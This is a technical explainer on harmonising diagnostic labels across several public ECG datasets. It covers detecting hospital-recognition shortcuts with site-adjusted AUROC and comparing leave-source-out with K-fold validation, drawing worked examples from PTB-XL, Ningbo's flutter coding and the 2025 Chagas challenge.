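PTB-XL has no ECGs with the plain code for right bundle branch block, because Wagner and colleagues used only separate codes for the complete and incomplete forms. The 17 labels that Leinonen and colleagues chose include the plain code and the incomplete form, but not the complete form. Up to 1,779 ECGs with a complete block therefore counted as not having right bundle branch block, while 3,759 counted as having it. The competition's organisers had scored the plain and complete codes as the same diagnosis. Merging the two codes would raise the prevalence of right bundle branch block in PTB-XL from zero to 2.5%.

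### Map the codes with cardiologists

Shandong Provincial Hospital used a different vocabulary, the American Heart Association (AHA) statements. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale multi-label 12-lead electrocardiogram database with standardized diagnostic statements*, list 44 primary statements and 15 modifiers that refine them. Leinonen and colleagues translated these into SNOMED CT codes with two cardiologists. Some of the translations were simple, while others needed a decision:

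| AHA code at Shandong | Shared label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | Incomplete right bundle branch block | Direct match |
| 50, 50+346, 50+347 | Atrial fibrillation | Ignore whether the ventricles respond fast or slowly |
| 30, alone or with five modifiers | Premature atrial contraction | Ignore the modifiers |
| 147 and 147+367 | T wave abnormal; T wave inversion | Let the modifier decide the label |
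| 82 (prolonged PR interval) | First-degree AV block | Merge two names for one finding |
| None | Sinus rhythm | Estimate the label |

The German data support merging "first-degree AV block" and "prolonged PR interval", the two names for slow conduction. Of the 1,012 ECGs with either label, 797 had the first, 340 had the second, and 125 had both.

Sinus rhythm was the hardest label to translate. Shandong's readers either marked an ECG as normal, which implies sinus rhythm, or listed its abnormalities without necessarily stating the rhythm. Leinonen and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression on the other four sources to predict the sinus rhythm label from the remaining 16 labels, then applied it to Shandong's abnormal ECGs. About 13,900 normal ECGs received the label automatically, and the regression assigned it to roughly 3,000 of the 9,400 or so abnormal ones.

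The regression used only each patient's list of diagnoses, not the ECG trace, so two Shandong patients with the same diagnoses always got the same result. It was also trained on data from hospitals that used the "sinus rhythm" label differently. According to Hudak, Georgia and CPSC gave it only to ECGs with no other label, whereas most German ECGs have it. Testing a model on sinus rhythm at Shandong therefore partly measures its agreement with this mix of labelling practices. A more cautious option is to treat the label as unknown for Shandong's abnormal ECGs.

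### Separate "absent" from "not recorded"

The heart's electrical axis is the average direction in which the signal spreads through the ventricles, and left axis deviation means it points too far to the left. The label appears on 24% of PTB-XL's ECGs and on none of CPSC's 10,330. The 2018 CPSC competition used only nine classes, so its labels probably never covered the axis.

A label therefore needs three values: present, absent and unknown. In training, a mask removes the unknown ones:

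loss for one ECG = Σⱼ mⱼ × costⱼ

Here costⱼ is the binary cross-entropy for label j, and the mask mⱼ is 0 if the label is unknown and 1 otherwise. Without the mask, every CPSC patient with a deviated axis would train the network to call the axis normal. Unknown labels also need to be left out of scoring.

Leinonen and colleagues excluded a label from scoring if the test source had no cases of it, but kept labels with very few cases. CPSC has only one ECG with right axis deviation, so the AUROC for that label depends on a single patient, yet it counts as much as any other in the average across 14 labels. Requiring a minimum number of positive cases would avoid this.

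### Atrial flutter at Ningbo

In Chapman-Ningbo, 18% of ECGs are labelled as flutter. Almost all of these come from Ningbo, which has no atrial fibrillation labels. Everywhere else in the table, fibrillation is at least three times as common as flutter.

The anomaly disappears when fibrillation and flutter are combined, since together they make up 21.7% of the ECGs at Shaoxing and 21.8% at Ningbo. The simplest explanation is that Ningbo's flutter code covers both. If Ningbo had the same four-to-one split of fibrillation to flutter as Shaoxing, about 6,100 of its flutter ECGs would show fibrillation.

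An abbreviation may have caused Ningbo's fibrillation cases to be recorded as flutter. In the merged Shaoxing-Ningbo release, "AF" stands for atrial flutter and "AFIB" for fibrillation, whereas most cardiologists write "AF" for fibrillation. Zheng, Guo and Chu (2022) report in *A large scale 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia study* that two physicians labelled each ECG and a senior physician settled disagreements. The team then exported the diagnoses and converted the letter labels into SNOMED CT codes. If Ningbo's staff had written "AF" for fibrillation, this conversion would have coded every such case as flutter. The paper doesn't document such a mistake, so this is a guess.

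There is also some evidence from the traces. In *Label noise and self-learning label correction in cardiac abnormalities classification* (2022), Gallego Vázquez, Breuss and colleagues trained a network that revised its own labels. After two passes through the data, it began picking 16 typical ECGs for each diagnosis and relabelling any ECG whose features closely resembled theirs. Most of the new fibrillation labels went to Ningbo recordings, but the network also often confused the two rhythms, so this is weaker evidence than the matching totals.

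With the four-to-one split, this error would lower the AUROC of a perfect fibrillation detector to about 0.93 on the merged test data, because one in seven of the supposed negatives would have fibrillation. The AUROC of a perfect flutter detector would fall to about 0.62.

Papers from 2026 handle the flutter code differently. Berger and colleagues accept the code as written and list flutter at 10.46% and fibrillation at 4.43% in their version of the data. Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026), in *BiMa-ECGSR*, call the Chinese flutter labels unusable. All 7,959 flutter cases in their filtered data have a code that they treat as ambiguous for fibrillation, so they count those ECGs as unknown when scoring fibrillation. They don't score flutter in the Chinese data.

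This avoids the false negatives, but every remaining fibrillation case then comes from Shaoxing, and Ningbo contributes only negatives. Merging the two rhythms into one label, "fibrillation or flutter", keeps cases from both hospitals, but a model trained on that label can't tell the rhythms apart. *EXGnet* (2025) merged them, although its stated reason was a shortage of data.

Labels taken from written reports can instead count flutter as fibrillation. *Data Augmentation for Electrocardiograms* (2022) labeled an ECG as fibrillation if the clinician's or the machine's reading contained any of several phrases, including "fibrillation/flutter". A patient with flutter could therefore be labeled positive for fibrillation in that dataset and negative at Ningbo.

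According to ECGBench's page on the merged release, records numbered up to JS10646 come from Shaoxing and higher ones from Ningbo, so anyone can separate the hospitals. Having cardiologists read 100 randomly chosen Ningbo ECGs labeled as flutter would largely settle how many actually show fibrillation. If 80 did, the true share would probably be between 72% and 88%.

### Re-read a sample

Zhao, Murphy and colleagues (2021) did something similar for left axis deviation, to find out why a network they had trained on 43,101 ECGs made mistakes. They randomly selected 50 ECGs that the network had flagged but that were labelled as having no deviation, and 50 labelled as deviated that it had missed. Two clinicians then judged each one.

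| Training label | Clinician 1: deviated / not / unsure | Clinician 2: deviated / not / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Deviated (50) | 7 / 38 / 5 | 8 / 38 / 4 |
| Not deviated (50) | 9 / 33 / 8 | 15 / 30 / 5 |

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected if each reader assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

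Excluding "unsure" answers, clinician 1 agreed with the label on 7 + 33 = 40 of 87 ECGs, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.460. Of the 87 ECGs, 45 were labelled as deviated and the clinician marked 16 as deviated, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is (45/87 × 16/87) + (42/87 × 71/87) = 0.489. Kappa is (0.460 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or −0.06. Clinician 2's kappa was −0.16. The clinicians agreed with each other on 80 of the 82 ECGs that both felt able to judge, a kappa of 0.92.

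The study shows that many labels were wrong among the network's apparent errors for this one condition, but not that labels across the whole dataset are no better than chance. The network had contradicted the label on all 100 ECGs, so the sample contains far more doubtful labels than a random one would. Even in this sample, the clinicians agreed with the network on just over half of the ECGs (47 of 87 and 53 of 91). Estimating the overall error rate would also require checking ECGs on which the network and the label agreed.

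Zhao and colleagues suggest that national habits may be partly responsible. UK textbooks require the QRS complex to point downwards in lead II to diagnose left axis deviation, but some Chinese textbooks don't. That difference can't explain the labels that the clinicians rejected, because none of the 6,086 training ECGs labelled with left axis deviation came from the Chinese recordings. PTB-XL supplied 5,146 and Georgia 940. Some of the Chinese recordings may instead be among the supposed false alarms, since nobody seems to have labelled their axes.

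Gallego Vázquez and colleagues had three cardiologists review 50 ECGs that their network had relabelled. The cardiologists rejected the original label in 52%, 66% and 52% of cases, but accepted the network's replacement in only 38%, 34% and 46%. The paper reports a multi-reader kappa of 0.88, which is too high to fit its other figures. Those allow about 0.6 at most for agreement on whether the original label was wrong.

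When readers from two hospitals label the same ECGs to test for an annotation shift, the ECGs should be a random sample from each site, with the existing labels hidden. Readers aren't needed to settle disagreements over measurements such as the electrical axis, heart rate and PR interval, because a team can calculate these from every site's traces and apply the same cut-offs.

### Where the labels come from

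| Label source | What a positive label means | Effect on a test at another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reading | The ECG software's rules detected the condition | The score partly measures how well the model imitates that software |
| Cardiologist over-reading | A cardiologist accepted or changed the software's reading | Closer to expert opinion, but local habits and the software's suggestion can still influence the label |
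| Discharge code | The hospital recorded the diagnosis for the stay | Some positive patients had a normal trace, so the score falls |
| Patient's own report | The patient knew about the diagnosis | Undiagnosed patients count as healthy, especially where testing is rare |

Machine readings can be consistently wrong. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which a cardiologist judged 19% of the software's atrial fibrillation diagnoses to be false alarms. A network trained on such labels can learn the software's mistakes and still score well at any hospital that uses the same program.

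*ECG-FM* (McKeen, Masood and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a foundation model on ECGs from two cities whose labels came from different sources. Cardiologists had over-read the ECGs from Toronto, while those from BIDMC in Boston had machine readings. The same text-processing system turned both into labels. The AUPRC was often lower in Boston, even though the pretraining data included ECGs from Boston and none from Toronto. The gap was narrower on a measure that adjusts for prevalence. The remaining gap was mostly in diagnoses that benefit from a cardiologist's judgement, so the paper attributes it to label quality. The patients also differ between the two cities, so the comparison can't prove that label quality is the cause.

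Discharge codes differ from the other sources because they record a patient's diagnoses, which may not show on a particular ECG. The ECGBench catalogue lists a set of discharge codes for 800,035 of the Boston ECGs. Suppose 100 patients have a discharge code for atrial fibrillation, but only 60 were in fibrillation during the ECG. A model that reads every trace perfectly would rank those 60 above all the patients without the code and could only guess about the other 40. Its AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The same model could score 1.0 at a hospital where cardiologists labelled the traces, and a team might mistake the difference for a failure to generalise.

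Some hospitals avoid part of the problem by using one labelling procedure throughout. Abreu and colleagues report that in CODE-II, a certified cardiologist labelled each ECG from a fixed list of 66 classes, and "normal" can't be combined with any other class. Free-text reports need more interpretation. *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (2024) found terms related to fibrillation or flutter in 68,165 of 623,566 Boston reports, and its instructions to the language models had to cover qualifiers such as "probable" and "possible". Two hospitals with identical reports will have different prevalences if they treat "possible" differently.

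### When harmonising adds error

Each correction can introduce new mistakes. Lomoio and colleagues followed the competition in mapping one SNOMED CT code to complete left bundle branch block, then found that the Shaoxing-Ningbo dictionary also uses that code for blocks of a single branch of the left bundle. The merged label therefore includes milder conduction faults in the Chinese data than in the German data.

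Excluding ECGs that don't fit the chosen labels changes which patients are in the dataset. *EXGnet* kept only recordings with exactly one rhythm class from its list, which left fewer than half of the Shaoxing and Ningbo data. This kind of filter tends to remove people with several diagnoses, who are often the sickest.

If a model corrects the labels it is later tested on, the corrections will tend to agree with its own predictions, which raises its score without making the model more accurate. But testing on uncorrected labels penalises a model where it is right and the label is wrong. The 12-lead network of Gallego Vázquez and colleagues scored 0.52 on the competition's hidden test data without label correction and 0.48 with it. Without a clean test set, they couldn't tell whether correction had made the model worse.

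Data publishers also revise labels. Nadi, writing for the competition's organisers, announced that they had relabelled three inconsistently coded classes at Ningbo and fixed formatting errors, which affected about 2% of the Ningbo and Shaoxing recordings. A team should keep the original codes next to the harmonised ones, with the reason for each decision. If two mappings are defensible, such as merging fibrillation with flutter or leaving the Ningbo cases out, the team can run the external test with both. If the result changes substantially, the labels need more work before the team concludes that the model is at fault.

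## Test whether the model recognises the hospital instead of the disease

Even with harmonised labels, some diagnoses are much more common at one hospital than at another. As the earlier example of low ejection fraction showed, the same ECG pattern means a higher risk where the condition is more common. A network that can tell where an ECG was recorded can adjust its predictions to match, and training favours this because it lowers the loss. At a new hospital, its predictions may reflect the wrong prevalence, for instance because the machines there affect the signal in the same way as those at a training hospital where the condition is common.

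Recognising the hospital also flatters the model in an internal test, where the training hospitals appear again.

### What the site alone can score

Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 ECGs each, and 200 patients at one and 20 at the other have a condition. A "model" that gives every ECG from the first hospital a score of 1 and every ECG from the second a score of 0 has a pooled AUROC of

AUROC from the site alone = (1 + a − b) / 2

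Here a is the first hospital's share of all cases (200/220, or 0.91), and b is its share of all ECGs without the condition (800/1,780, or 0.45). The AUROC is 0.73, even though the model ranks patients within each hospital at random.

With more than two sites, one can rank them by prevalence and count the pairs in the same way. The counts that Leinonen and colleagues published for the five-source collection give these results:

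| Label | Source with the highest prevalence | AUROC from the source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | CPSC (30%) | 0.83 |
| Sinus rhythm | PTB (85%) | 0.81 |
| Atrial flutter | Chapman-Ningbo (18%) | 0.79 |
| Atrial fibrillation | CPSC (22%) | 0.66 |

The three highest figures are for labels whose counts depend heavily on coding habits. If a network recognises that an ECG is from Ningbo and calls its fibrillation "flutter", its answer matches the label, so it scores higher on the pooled test by learning the hospital's coding.

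### Compare patients only within their own site

The site can't help a model to rank two patients from the same hospital. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, therefore assess performance within each centre and then average the results:

adjusted AUROC = Σ w_c × AUROC_c

The weight w_c is centre c's share of all the cases. The average can be calculated only if every centre has patients both with and without the condition.

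A study of chest X-rays shows how far the pooled and adjusted figures can differ. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

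| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled, using only the hospital's prevalence | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.733 |
| Indiana University network (external) | 0.815 |

The average within-hospital score, weighted by cases, is 0.80, which is close to the external result and well below the pooled score of 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the pooled score, a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia is compared with an NIH patient without it, so a network can get all of these pairs right by recognising the hospital. Training on both hospitals also did little to improve the ranking within each of them, since networks trained and tested at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH.

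A pooled AUROC higher than the AUROC at each site doesn't prove that the network has learned a shortcut. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, but 0.862 on the two pooled. It had never seen an NIH image, so it could not have learned how rare pneumonia was there. The NIH images must have received lower pneumonia scores for some other reason, such as healthier lungs or different image processing. The pooled AUROC is misleading whether the network was trained at one hospital or both, but only a network trained at both can have learned how common pneumonia is at each.

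### Can a network tell where an ECG was recorded?

Leinonen and colleagues tested how distinguishable their five sources were by training the residual network described earlier on 70% of the collection and using it to predict the source of each remaining ECG.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the largest source) | 0.424 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.625 |
| ECG, age and sex | 0.969 |
| ECG, age, sex and diagnoses | 0.973 |

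A network can identify some of the sources from the diagnoses alone, and nearly all of them from the trace with age and sex. Given only the diagnoses, the network assigned more of the Georgia ECGs to Chapman-Ningbo than to Georgia. It also often mistook German ECGs for Shandong ones, probably because sinus rhythm dominates both datasets.

Some of the cues may come from the preprocessing. A ten-second recording fills 2,500 of the network's 4,096 input points, and zeros fill the rest. CPSC recordings last up to 144 seconds and Shandong recordings up to 60, so the network could use a recording's length to identify its source. Leinonen and colleagues recommend routinely checking for such systematic differences between sources.

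The cue isn't always so easy to guess. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (2026, *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*) trained a network on 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and UK Biobank. It named the right cohort for 93.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a cohort's ECGs the network finds with how often it is right when it names that cohort, was only 77.1%. F1 depends less on the cohorts' sizes than the first figure does, so the network probably recognised some of the smaller cohorts less well. The researchers could not attribute its success to the ECG device, the software, or the patients' sex, age or other illnesses.

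In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models* (2023), Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 in sinus rhythm from each of PTB-XL, the Chapman-Ningbo data and Georgia. They matched the patients by age and sex and divided each ECG by its largest voltage. An algorithm that was not given the diagnoses or sources still placed ECGs from different sources in partly separate regions, so differences in age, sex, peak voltage or the proportion of atrial fibrillation do not fully explain the separation.

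If a model can recognise the hospital from many cues, correcting one of them will not stop it. In the X-ray study, metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image were strong clues to the hospital. But the network divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### When recognising the site changes the result

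If a model can accurately identify the hospital from an ECG, a diagnostic model can use the same cue, but it gains little from doing so unless the diagnosis is much more common at some hospitals than at others. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues compared sex, which a network can easily read from an ECG, with diabetes, which is hard to detect, and varied how evenly each outcome was spread across the cohorts. Bias appeared only when the outcome was both hard to predict and unevenly distributed.

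The two hypothetical hospitals with 200 and 20 cases show why. We assume that scores within each hospital are normally distributed and that the network optimally combines each hospital's prevalence with the evidence from the trace.

| | AUROC within each hospital | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to detect | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Easy to detect | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Hospital shortcuts are a bigger worry for labels that cardiologists can't read from the trace, such as diabetes, than for those they can. When an outcome is hard to predict from the ECG, a model that recognises the hospital ranks almost every pair of patients from different sites by their hospitals' prevalence. If the outcome is easy to predict, the evidence in the trace usually outweighs the difference in prevalence, and the model already performs so well that recognising the hospital can add little.

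Zech and colleagues tested directly whether a difference in prevalence between hospitals changes what a network learns. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed. The column for the hospital alone applies the formula above to the resulting prevalences.

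| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | Internal AUROC | External AUROC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better internally as the prevalence became more unequal. At Indiana, it did worse in all four unequal cases than in the balanced one, but the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the external figures are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. The internal figures are much stronger evidence that the network used the difference in prevalence.

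In the extreme case, every recording from a source has the same label. This can happen when a team adds a disease registry to make up for a shortage of cases. The main data in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) came from a Canadian breast-screening programme in which 1.29% of examinations were suspicious. Adding only abnormal cases from two other datasets lowered the AUROC on the same Canadian test patients from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. A classifier could still tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly after identical preprocessing.

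The paper suggests that the added cases pushed the model towards detecting the image's source. But when the researchers also added abnormal cases from the other datasets to the test, the AUROC was still only about 0.65, which doesn't fit this explanation well. All the normal images in that test were Canadian, so a model that had learned to flag the added datasets should have scored much higher. The added cases also had more obvious tumours than those found in screening, which may explain some of the fall.

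### The PhysioNet Challenge 2025

An ECG competition on Chagas disease, part of the annual series whose 2021 edition supplied four of the five sources, had the same kind of data. Blood tests can confirm the infection, but endemic regions have too few of them, so teams had to rank patients by their ECGs to decide who should be tested first (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025, *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*). The score was the share of all Chagas cases that a model placed in the top 5% of its ranking, because many parts of Brazil can test roughly 5% of patients. Random ranking finds 5% of the cases on average.

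Of the three training sources, only CODE-15% has both positive and negative recordings. It comes from the Brazilian telehealth network, and its Chagas labels rely on patients' own reports. SaMi-Trop is a Brazilian cohort of patients with Chagas heart disease, all confirmed positive by blood tests. The organisers assumed that everyone in PTB-XL was negative because Chagas disease isn't endemic in Europe.

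A model that ranked recordings only by source would put SaMi-Trop first, CODE-15% second and PTB-XL last. The three sources contain 359,031 recordings, so the top 5% contains 17,952 of them.

| Source | Recordings | Prevalence | Cases | Places in the top 5% | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop | 1,631 | 100% | 1,631 | 1,631 | 1,631 |
| CODE-15% | 335,621 | 1.92% | 6,444 | 16,321 | 313 |
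| PTB-XL | 21,779 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 359,031 | 2.25% | 8,075 | 17,952 | 1,944 |

A source-only model finds 1,944 of 8,075 cases, or 24%, without any information about the heart. Almost all of this comes from SaMi-Trop, which makes up less than 0.5% of the recordings. Recognising only PTB-XL would raise the score from 5% to just 5.3%, because far too many CODE-15% recordings would remain to choose from. The source-only model's AUROC is 0.63, so the shortcut looks much smaller on that measure.

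A team that tests its model on a random part of the pooled training data can therefore get a misleading result. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) describes the fifth-placed entry, which scored 0.439 in cross-validation on CODE-15% and SaMi-Trop together. If the entry put every SaMi-Trop recording in the top 5%, it found less than 30% of the cases in CODE-15%, the only source where the score can't come from recognising the cohort. Unreliable labels could explain part of the shortfall, since 1,825 CODE-15% patients have some ECGs labelled positive and others negative.

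The hidden test data prevented this problem. They came from three Brazilian cohorts that were not in the training data, all with blood-test results for both infected and uninfected people. The organisers scored each cohort separately, so a model that recognised only the cohort would score just 5%. Prevalence was already about 2% in ELSA-Brasil. To bring REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 to the same level, the organisers included many slightly altered copies of the negative recordings, made by adding noise, applying filters and changing the sampling rate.

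| | REDS-II (validation) | REDS-II (test) | SaMi-Trop 3 (test) | ELSA-Brasil (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence before copying | 54.9% | 50% | 28.5% | 2.04% |
| Median score | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| Winning team's score | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |

In ELSA-Brasil, which has about 280 cases among 13,739 people, the median model found 28 of them, compared with 14 expected from random ranking. Reyna and colleagues consider this cohort the closest to a national screening programme. SaMi-Trop 3 has patients similar to those in REDS-II, but the models scored lower on it, which Reyna and colleagues attribute to different ECG machines and collection practices. ELSA-Brasil also used different machines, and more of its participants had no symptoms.

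The copies equalise the prevalence but add no new people. The REDS-II test set has only 280 negative recordings, each appearing about 48 times, so the false alarms that fill most of the top 5% may come from around 14 original recordings. Small differences between teams on this test set may mean little, since the runner-up's score fell from 0.440 to 0.357 between the two parts of REDS-II while the winner's rose slightly.

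These results don't show that the models relied on a shortcut. REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil were both new to the models, so losing a cue from the training sources doesn't explain why the models did much worse on one than on the other. The organisers' explanation, that the cohorts differed in disease spectrum and machines, is more plausible. Prevalence was equalised, so the gap isn't simply an effect of how common the disease was. The median scores were above 5% in every cohort, so the typical model had learned something about the disease or its effects on the heart.

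The results also don't show that the models were free of shortcuts. A good detector of Chagas heart disease should rank SaMi-Trop patients first, but a model that recognises the cohort would do the same and get the same pooled training score. To tell the two apart, a team could train one model with SaMi-Trop and another without it, then compare both on CODE-15% and on an external cohort that includes infected and uninfected people.

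### A procedure for testing a model

The steps below are ordered from least to most work. They apply to departments and machines within a hospital as well as to whole hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether an X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

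1. Calculate what the site alone would score for each label. Give every test ECG its site's prevalence in the training data as a score, then apply the same measure that will be used for the model. This needs only a table of counts. If the result is close to chance, differences in prevalence can't have raised the pooled score much for that label.

2. Train a site classifier with the diagnostic model's architecture and preprocessing, and divide the data by patient. Compare its accuracy with the largest site's share of the data, and look at each site separately, because a high overall figure can hide small sites that the network rarely recognises. If the diagnostic model builds on a foundation model, whose features can themselves cluster by cohort, the team should also test those features. Removing obvious cues, such as recording length, and repeating the test shows how much of the site information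 remains.

3. Calculate the model's AUROC within each site and report it next to the pooled figure, with the number of cases. The case-weighted average is a useful summary but can hide a poor result at one site. Meisner and colleagues give the example of an average of 0.70 from centres ranging from 0.55 to 0.85, and argue that 0.68 with a range of 0.64 to 0.72 may be preferable. A site with only cases or only healthy patients has no AUROC, so the team has to say which sites it left out.

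4. Retrain with matched prevalence. For the label in question, draw patients from each site so that the condition is equally common everywhere, then train a second model on a sample of the same size with the original prevalences. Test both on the same external data. If the matched model does worse internally but better externally, the original was probably using the site.

Matching works for only one label at a time, since balancing atrial fibrillation can unbalance sinus rhythm. It also leaves differences in severity, so a network could still learn that one hospital's cases are easier to spot. Matching isn't possible for the Chagas data, because SaMi-Trop has no negative recordings and PTB-XL has no positive ones. A team could instead train on CODE-15% alone, or find uninfected people recorded in the same clinics and on the same machines as the SaMi-Trop patients.

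## Split the data by hospital to estimate performance at a new one

A model that passes the shortcut tests may still do worse at a new hospital. To estimate how much worse, a team has to hold back some of its ECGs for testing, and how it splits them determines what the test measures.

### By recording, by patient or by source

| Split | Question it answers | What can leak from test to training |
|---|---|---|
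| By recording | How well does the model read further ECGs from the same people? | The patient's identity and the hospital's habits |
| By patient | How well does it read new patients at the same hospitals? | The hospital's habits |
| By source | How well does it work at a hospital that supplied no training data? | Nothing, if no patient appears in two sources and the team makes no choices using the test source |

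Splitting by recording causes data leakage because an ECG is distinctive enough to identify a person. A network in *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) matched people's ECGs across separate sessions in two public datasets it had not been trained on, with equal error rates of 4.2% and 9.8%. (At the equal error rate, the system accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one.) If nine of a patient's ten ECGs are in the training set, all labelled with a low ejection fraction, a network can get the tenth right by recognising the patient. In a random split with a 20% test set, if one of a patient's two ECGs lands in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

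Splitting by patient removes this leak. The most thorough version tests on one person at a time and trains on everyone else, as *Deep Discriminative Feature Fusion of Convolutional and Attention-Based Recurrent Representations* (2026) does for detecting stress from ECGs. But the test subjects still come from the same dataset as the training subjects, so the result estimates how well the model works on new people but not at new hospitals.

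A team splitting data by source also has to decide what counts as a source. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) used ten sites in three US health systems. Seven supplied the training and internal test patients, and the other three, one from each system, supplied only external test patients. Sites in the same health system may share machines, software and referral habits, so holding out a whole system would have been a harder test. The share of patients with a low ejection fraction was almost identical in the internal and external tests (8.71% and 8.72%), so the external result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at hospitals where the condition is rarer or more common.

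### K-fold and leave-source-out validation

A single split tests the model on only part of the data. Cross-validation repeats the split so that every ECG is in the test part once. Suppose a team has four sources and wants to know how its model will do at a fifth. Random K-fold validation, with K = 4, works like this:

1. Pool the ECGs from all four sources and deal them at random into four equal parts, called folds, keeping the share of each diagnosis similar in every fold.
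2. Train a model on three folds and score it on the fourth.
3. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once, and average the four scores.
4. Train the final model on all four folds.

Leave-source-out validation changes only the first step. Each source becomes a fold, whatever its size, so every score comes from a hospital or group of hospitals that the model wasn't trained on. The final model is trained on all the data in both cases, so only the estimate of its performance differs.

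Leinonen and colleagues measured which procedure better estimates performance at an unseen source. They set aside one source of the five-source collection, ran both procedures on the other four, and tested the final model on the source they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the five sources. The error is the cross-validation estimate minus the AUROC at the unseen source, so a positive error means the estimate was too high.

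### Macro- and micro-averaging

A model that predicts 17 labels has 17 AUROCs, and two averages are commonly used to reduce them to one number. The macro-average is the mean of the 17, so a label with 50 cases counts as much as one with 50,000. The micro-average puts the scores for every combination of ECG and label into one list and calculates a single AUROC from it. Common labels dominate the result, and a model can also raise it by giving common labels higher scores than rare ones.

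Micro-averaged AUROC can give a model a lot of credit just for knowing which labels are common. A model that ignores the ECG and always scores each label by its overall prevalence, such as 0.44 for sinus rhythm and 0.01 for left bundle branch block, has an AUROC of 0.5 for every label and therefore a macro-average of 0.5. Its micro-average, calculated from the label counts in the five-source collection, is 0.79. Micro-averaged AUROC therefore depends heavily on the label mix, and it can fall at a new hospital simply because different diagnoses are common there.

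Rare labels make the macro-average noisy. Berger and colleagues point out that 13 labels in the standard PTB-XL test set have fewer than ten cases each. Of the 28 methods they surveyed, 25 were reported with the macro-average as the main result, and ten had no results for individual labels. They recommend reporting AUROC and AUPRC for each label with confidence intervals, and leaving out labels with too few test cases.

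### What the 2024 comparison found

The table gives the errors in macro-averaged AUROC. The spread is the standard deviation across the five unseen sources. Logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used 22 features (20 measurements from one ECG lead, plus age and sex), while the two neural networks used the full trace.

| Model | 4-fold: mean error | 4-fold: spread | Leave-source-out: mean error | Leave-source-out: spread |
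|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

The 4-fold estimate was too high on average for every model. The leave-source-out estimate was close to right for three of the four models and slightly too low for the transformer. The micro-averaged errors follow the same pattern. Logistic regression had the largest error, at 0.180 with 4-fold validation, compared with 0.008 with leave-source-out.

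However, with only five unseen sources and a spread of 0.137, the residual network's mean error of −0.006 is uncertain by about 0.137/√5, or 0.06. The difference between the two methods is more certain, because both estimates are compared with the same result at the unseen source. The 4-fold estimate was higher for all four models, by 0.05 to 0.12.

Even when the mean error is near zero, the estimate can also be inaccurate for a particular hospital. If the residual network had a leave-source-out AUROC of 0.85, a result of 0.71 at the next hospital would be only one standard deviation away. Leinonen and colleagues still found that leave-source-out validation had a lower root mean square error, which combines the mean error and the spread, for every model. The difference was small for the transformer (0.045 against 0.048) and large for XGBoost (0.026 against 0.076).

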